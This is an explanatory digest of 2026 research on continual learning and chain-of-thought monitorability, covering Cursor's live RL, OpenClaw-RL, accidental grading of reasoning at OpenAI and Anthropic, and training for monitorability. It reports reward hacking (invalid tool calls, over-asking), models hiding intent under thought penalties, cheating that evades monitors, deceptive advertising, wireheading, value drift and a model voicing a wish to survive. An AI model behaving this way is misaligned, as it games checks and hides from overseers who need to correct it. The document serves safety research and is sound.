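Cursor trains one model on many users' reactions, which avoids the cost of keeping separate weights for each user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for Composer, the company's coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs tests to catch regressions before releasing the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

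The short cycle keeps training on-policy or nearly so. But users' reactions are noisy, and each update needs a large batch to make progress. Cursor uses these reactions because a simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well but not the person directing the agent.

In live comparisons, the updated Composer 1.5 made edits that stayed in the code 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Its response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. Edits and follow-ups are also natural sources of reward, so the comparison doesn't independently test code quality. A user might keep a faulty edit because they haven't noticed the fault.

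Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained such calls. Training made ordinary failures less likely but didn't penalize the discarded attempts, so invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

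The other shortcut was asking too many questions. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −1 if not. If the model has a 40% chance of success, editing earns −0.2 on average, while asking for clarification earns 0. Asking is sometimes the right choice, but Cursor's reward didn't discourage the model from asking too often. When monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall steeply, Cursor changed the reward.

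Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users complain when they don't get what they need, so each cheat works like a bug report. The argument is fair for faults that users can see, but weaker for a security hole that appears months later or for behaviour that users like but shouldn't, such as flattery.

### OpenClaw-RL: learning one user's preferences

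*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster method that learns from individual conversations. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer. When the user replies, a judge model votes several times on whether the reply shows that the agent's last response was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint. The agent's model then rescores its response with the hint in context, as in SDPO.

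For example, suppose the user dislikes bold text and the model's four most likely next tokens hold all the probability. A marker that starts bold text has probability 0.60, and an ordinary word has 0.30. With the hint in context, these probabilities become 0.01 and 0.80. The log-ratios are −4.09 and +0.98, but the method limits each to between −1 and +1, then multiplies it by the token's original probability. The result is −0.60 for the marker and +0.29 for the word. Without the limit, the marker's value would be −2.46 and would dominate the update.

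Another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the users in the experiment. They had the agent work on grade-school mathematics problems, and each had a style preference. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Training ran after every 16 samples. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first response met the user's preferences three times in a row.

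| Method | Three users share a model | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Rewards helped more than hints because every scored reply gave a reward, while only some contained a correction. Training on both clearly beat the memory systems only when the three users shared a model. With separate models, the averages were nearly the same, and for the student, training took more sessions than Mem0 (19.2 versus 13.4). Wang and colleagues note that saved memories take up space in the context every time, whereas changed weights don't. But a user can delete a memory much more easily than undo a weight update.

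In a different test of the method, on problems that require tools, responses kept getting longer, and by the end about half of them hit the length limit. Limiting the log-ratios reduced this share to about a fifth.

### How values might change after release

The student in this experiment was trying to hide their use of AI for homework. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of an August 2026 series on continual learning, uses the case to show how live training can reward questionable behaviour. Developers can choose training tasks carefully before release, but afterwards the model learns from whatever tasks people give it. The essay compares the effect to people becoming less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours.

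The concern goes beyond one bad habit because narrow training sometimes has broad effects. A model trained on a limited kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues' student rewarded only answers without bold text, numbered lists and similar formatting, so their result doesn't show any wider change in values. The essay suggests that developers could keep training the model's character after release, perhaps by doing a small amount of this training before each new version goes live.

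A model's values could also change through its own reasoning. A model that has to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and might decide that one always comes first. The essay uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the broader process, in which an agent comes to see its various values as examples of a simpler principle. This could improve the agent's values or lead to disaster, as when someone concludes that only suffering matters and that killing everyone would end it. In an ordinary chat, such a conclusion disappears with the context, but an agent with memory can save it and may start every later session from it.

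Agents may not question their values in this way. They could think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worthwhile, and developers may train them not to ask. But the essay argues that planning already involves asking whether subgoals are worth pursuing, and that unfamiliar situations may lead agents to ask the same about higher-level goals. Developers may even encourage this. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about how likely such reflection is.

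Herd points out that a new belief can change an agent's behaviour even if its values stay the same. If an agent aims to be honest with people and then concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, it would aim to be honest with them too. Preventing this would be difficult because the agent needs to learn new beliefs to do its job. Herd's evidence from existing models is anecdotal, including chats in which ChatGPT claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd recommends giving current agents memory and testing how their beliefs and values change, since these tests could include even agents that aren't very capable.

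Shared memory could spread such changes from one copy of a model to others. The August essay relies on Alex Mallen's argument that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a copy that has them also has a reason to pass them on. A copy that merely prefers short answers has no such reason. The argument does not cover how likely these values are to arise. Sharing memory can also be useful, since a correction could reach every copy as quickly as a mistake.

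A commenter added that agents which keep learning may try to take control of their own reward, a behaviour known as wireheading. The essay's reply is that continual learning does make this more likely, but a learning agent doesn't need access to the mechanism that rewards it. Composer's broken tool calls were a much milder case, in which the model influenced which of its failures counted.

### Tests and filters before release

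Developers currently test a model before release and can expect to deploy the same weights they tested. With continual learning, the test results may apply to a version that is no longer in use. Cursor tests every new version, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time to examine each one's behaviour thoroughly.

Text memory creates a similar problem even if the weights stay fixed. A developer could test the model with a large artificial memory, but it would be hard to imitate months of real work in which each event depends on earlier ones. Repeated tests during use would be more realistic but expensive. The August essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will suffice if updates are in text and can't move the agent too far from the tested version.

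Removing dangerous information from the pretraining data may also become less effective. A current model can read such information after release, but only as much as fits in its context. An agent that keeps learning could build up the missing knowledge over time. Someone could also teach it harmful material one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

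### The case for readable, bounded updates

According to the August essay, all these risks are much smaller when updates are readable, meaning people can tell what the agent has learned from them, and bounded, meaning the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Limiting each update isn't enough to bound drift, because many small changes can add up, as they could under DeepSeek's KL penalty for R1-Zero.

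A saved note can be readable and limited in length. If an agent writes "skip the tests when the deadline is close", a monitor can find the sentence and a developer can delete it. Finding and removing the same lesson from billions of weights would be much harder. A filter can also check only what the agent kept, instead of everything it read.

Readable memory would add to what overseers can learn from a chain of thought. It could also help an agent explain its past actions by keeping a record of those that no longer fit in its context, though only an honest agent would report that record accurately. Continual learning might make models safer by letting developers correct bad behaviour soon after it appears. But the essay notes that a good method for teaching skills won't necessarily work for values.

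Storing lessons as text isn't always safer than storing them in a model's weights. An agent could copy a file containing its personality and lessons far more easily than it could steal its own weights. A note may also leave out the real reason for a decision, so researchers would need to test whether notes are faithful as well as readable.

Competition may also push developers towards weight updates. Byrnes argues that language models, if they can invent whole new fields at all, would need weight updates to do it. According to the essay, text will plausibly be enough for most office work but not for the hardest research. The essay suggests that companies may then keep their least restricted learning agents in-house and release tested snapshots to the public. Ordinary users would be less exposed to untested changes, but companies would use the agents that are hardest to test in some of their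 most important research.

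## When graders could see the reasoning: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep a model's chain of thought out of its reward, so that people can still check it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2026, both disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see the reasoning while training models they later released. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Anthropic said it didn't know how much its error mattered. Two papers from October 2026 describe the opposite approach, training models to write more informative reasoning, and report gains on models with up to 120 billion parameters.

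### Why developers avoid rewarding thoughts

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating on a test. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only the actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor.

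OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of the other attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

When the reward depends only on the result, the model isn't penalised for what it writes in its reasoning, so training puts little pressure on it to leave a thought out. A grader that reads the reasoning can add such a penalty. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task, and all four pass by exploiting the same loophole in the tests, earning a reward of 1 each. The grader then takes 0.5 off two of them because of their reasoning. The rewards are now 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so GRPO gives the first two attempts an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Training then favours the reasoning that wasn't penalised, but it doesn't discourage the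 loophole, because all four attempts used it.

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a model penalized for bad thoughts cheated somewhat less but learned to hide its intent when it did cheat. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought until they understand the effects better. A few months later, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which they said may be fragile.

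*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training can change a model's reasoning even when the grader sees only the answer. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. DeepSeek showed its helpfulness reward model only R1's final summary, but R1's reasoning could still have changed in similar ways.

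### OpenAI's discovery

OpenAI uses language models to grade some training tasks, and the models' scores feed into the reward. In some runs, these graders saw the chain of thought as well as the answer. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and scanned its earlier training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had sent Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, a draft of its own report. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

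OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the scores. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

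In separate experiments, OpenAI graded the chain of thought on purpose to see how much of this training it takes to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. The amounts it tried weren't enough. In all but one of these experiments, graders saw the reasoning in more samples than they had during the training of any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It still worries about effects too small for these checks to detect. The comparison of graders couldn't rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. That would be 1% of 1.5%, or 1.5 attempts in 10,000. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, which Redwood considers possible, this would amount to 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more training than in almost any published experiment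 on how fast monitorability declines. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive.

The reasoning could also change in rare cases without affecting the monitorability score. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower reward each time. The model might stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. This would involve only about 15 attempts per million (the review gives 150, apparently because of a multiplication error). OpenAI's experiments don't rule this out, because training may change rare remarks about goals at a different rate than it changes confident phrasing.

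Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed remarks about power-seeking or other concerning thoughts. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do damage. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that a model had bad goals. The estimate depends on trusting OpenAI, which withheld the evidence for some of its statements, so a reader who suspects selective reporting has good reason to remain unconvinced.

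### Anthropic's repeated errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. It accidentally broke with this practice in later models. In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview, while Redwood's review applies it to all three models.

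In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score a response roughly as a human rater would. A preference model may give a lower score because of what the reasoning contains, while a program that only compares the answer with a key gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains. The reasoning therefore probably influenced the reward in fewer than 8% of episodes.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, the model's performance didn't suffer. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the model doesn't rely on hidden meanings in the exact wording. But the test can't detect thoughts that the model leaves out. Anthropic also reports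 a second, smaller departure from its policy, in which it used filters that could read the chain of thought to help select some fine-tuning data from earlier models' transcripts.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a bug, earlier than the 8% error, that let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that the smaller Opus 4.6 error should have led Anthropic to change its procedures.

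Redwood Research speculates that many teams built training environments separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would almost certainly have exposed it. The chance of finding no affected episode is about 0.02%. The same inspection would have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time. An automated check could do better by altering only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and testing whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process.

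The criticism is mostly about the risk such errors pose with later models. If developers plan to rely on safety tests while AI systems do more of the development work, an unnoticed bug could make the tests misleading just when the models become dangerous. Redwood grants that protecting the chain of thought wasn't a top priority, because Anthropic's risk report relied little on it, and doesn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. In the same essay, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure, but OpenAI later disclosed its own accident, so outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour whether a grader has seen its reasoning.

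Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is less because of the accidents than because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so ordinary training on answers also shapes their thoughts.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training for monitorability directly. Their reward uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In this case, it measures how much the chain of thought helps to predict the model's output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt $x$, and attempt $i$ has chain of thought $z_i$ and output $o_i$. Let $\bar{p}_i$ be the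 probability of that output averaged over all the chains of thought in the group, including its own. The reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens.

Suppose one of four attempts at the divisor problem explains why to add one to each exponent and then answers "12", treated here as a single token. The model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 after that explanation and 0.1 after each of the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. If "12" had been equally likely after all four, the reward would have been zero. A chain of thought that led just as clearly to "6" would also get 1.10, because this reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

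A model might raise this reward by developing a private code that links its thoughts to its outputs. To discourage this, the method penalizes changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an output. The reward affects only the chain-of-thought tokens. It also stops increasing once an attempt is among the most informative in its group, so training concentrates on the rest. The method uses no monitor, and Bakker and Anwar (2026), summarising the work, say it therefore avoids training against one.

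One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that the researchers had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. The table shows the results on held-out problems.

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Cheating caught | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual-information reward | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

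The reasoning in the last row was about as long as in the second, so extra text explains little of the gain. The share of attempts that cheated without being caught fell from about 85% to 17%. Correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mostly because the model shifted towards chains of thought that it could already turn into correct code.

The method also partly reversed the effects of training gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. That training had lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Anwar and colleagues recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The loss was small, but it shows that rewarding brevity can make reasoning less informative even if no grader judges its content.

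On a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been deliberately damaged, a monitor that read partial reasoning became better at predicting whether the response to a harmful request would be safe. Its balanced accuracy on one benchmark rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, though the model's reasoning became shorter. These tests limited reasoning to 500 tokens, and Anwar and colleagues say further work has to establish whether the gains survive continued training and attempts at evasion.

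### Rewarding models for admitting what influenced them

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does use a monitor's judgement as a reward. The researchers add something to a prompt, such as a hint or an incentive to deceive, and train the model to describe the addition's influence. One language model checks whether the answer matches the outcome the addition encourages and, in a separate call, whether the reasoning gives the addition as a reason.

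| Answer matches the encouraged outcome | Reasoning credits the addition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

This reward favours openness, unlike a penalty for bad thoughts. But in the deception tasks, the encouraged outcome is a dishonest answer. A model that deceives and admits it in its reasoning earns 4, while one that answers honestly earns 0. Training could therefore make misbehaviour easier to detect partly by making it more common.

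In an example from Fu and colleagues, a company wants more downloads for a "privacy-friendly" app that secretly collects data. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote that it refused to deceive anyone, then advertised the app's privacy. After training with any of three methods, the model still advertised the app's privacy, but its reasoning connected that choice to downloads. The other two methods use self-distillation, in which a teacher with extra instructions favours reasoning that explains the addition's role.

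They tested three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, each with three training methods and three monitors. Monitorability scores rose in all 27 combinations, by between 0.01 and 30.5 points out of 100. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, whose score with one of the monitors rose from 45.8 to 76.3.

Such scores can be too high. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with a hint and 30% without it, so at least half of its hinted answers are due to the hint. If a monitor detects the hint's influence in 70% of hinted answers, the standard measure divides 70% by 50% and caps the result at 100%. But if the monitor flagged every answer the model would have given anyway, it caught only 40% of those caused by the hint. Using the lower estimate, Fu and colleagues still found improvements in 26 of the 27 combinations.

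The problem also affects OpenAI's evidence about its accident, because the company's monitorability score uses the generous measure for tests of this kind. In the example, that measure would stay at 100% even if the monitor went from flagging 70% of hinted answers to flagging 50%, so a steady score is weaker evidence than it appears.

Fu and colleagues tested only whether models disclose added influences, and didn't test models instructed to conceal them. Neither paper shows what would happen in a frontier training run, where much longer reinforcement learning might expose weaknesses in either reward.

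### Correct steps and acceptable thoughts

OpenAI's warning about penalizing bad thoughts isn't strong evidence against rewarding correct steps in mathematics. Critics that score mathematical steps reward valid ones, which human readers also want. Later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so a model gains little by writing a valid step and then ignoring it. By contrast, a grader that scores thoughts for acceptability may reward a model for stating good intentions that have no effect on what it does.

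The distinction between rewarding correct steps and penalizing bad thoughts is less clear on tasks with loopholes. If a coding model writes that it will hard-code the expected output, a critic looking for correct steps may give the plan a low score because it isn't a valid solution. The model then has an incentive to keep the shortcut and change the explanation, as it would under a penalty for bad thoughts. Models have already learned to exploit step critics by repeating text or splitting one step into many, so a reward for correctness can change how a model presents its reasoning.

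The reassuring results from OpenAI's accident don't apply to step critics either, because that grader scored 1.5% of attempts and its scores barely changed when it saw the reasoning. A step critic scores the reasoning in far more attempts, and its scores are supposed to depend on that reasoning. The experiments with step critics mostly measured accuracy, so they don't show whether monitorability changed. To test this directly, researchers could train one model with step rewards and another on outcomes alone, then compare how well monitors detect cheating by each.

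### Declines without a grader

Monitorability can also fall for reasons unrelated to grading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its chain of thought shows. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

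Monitorability has already declined in recent models. OpenAI's own report on Astra, quoted in the essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, found it less monitorable than earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports signs of weakening monitorability in tests before release. According to TNW (2026), Greenblatt called Astra's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems without visible reasoning "extremely concerning". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".
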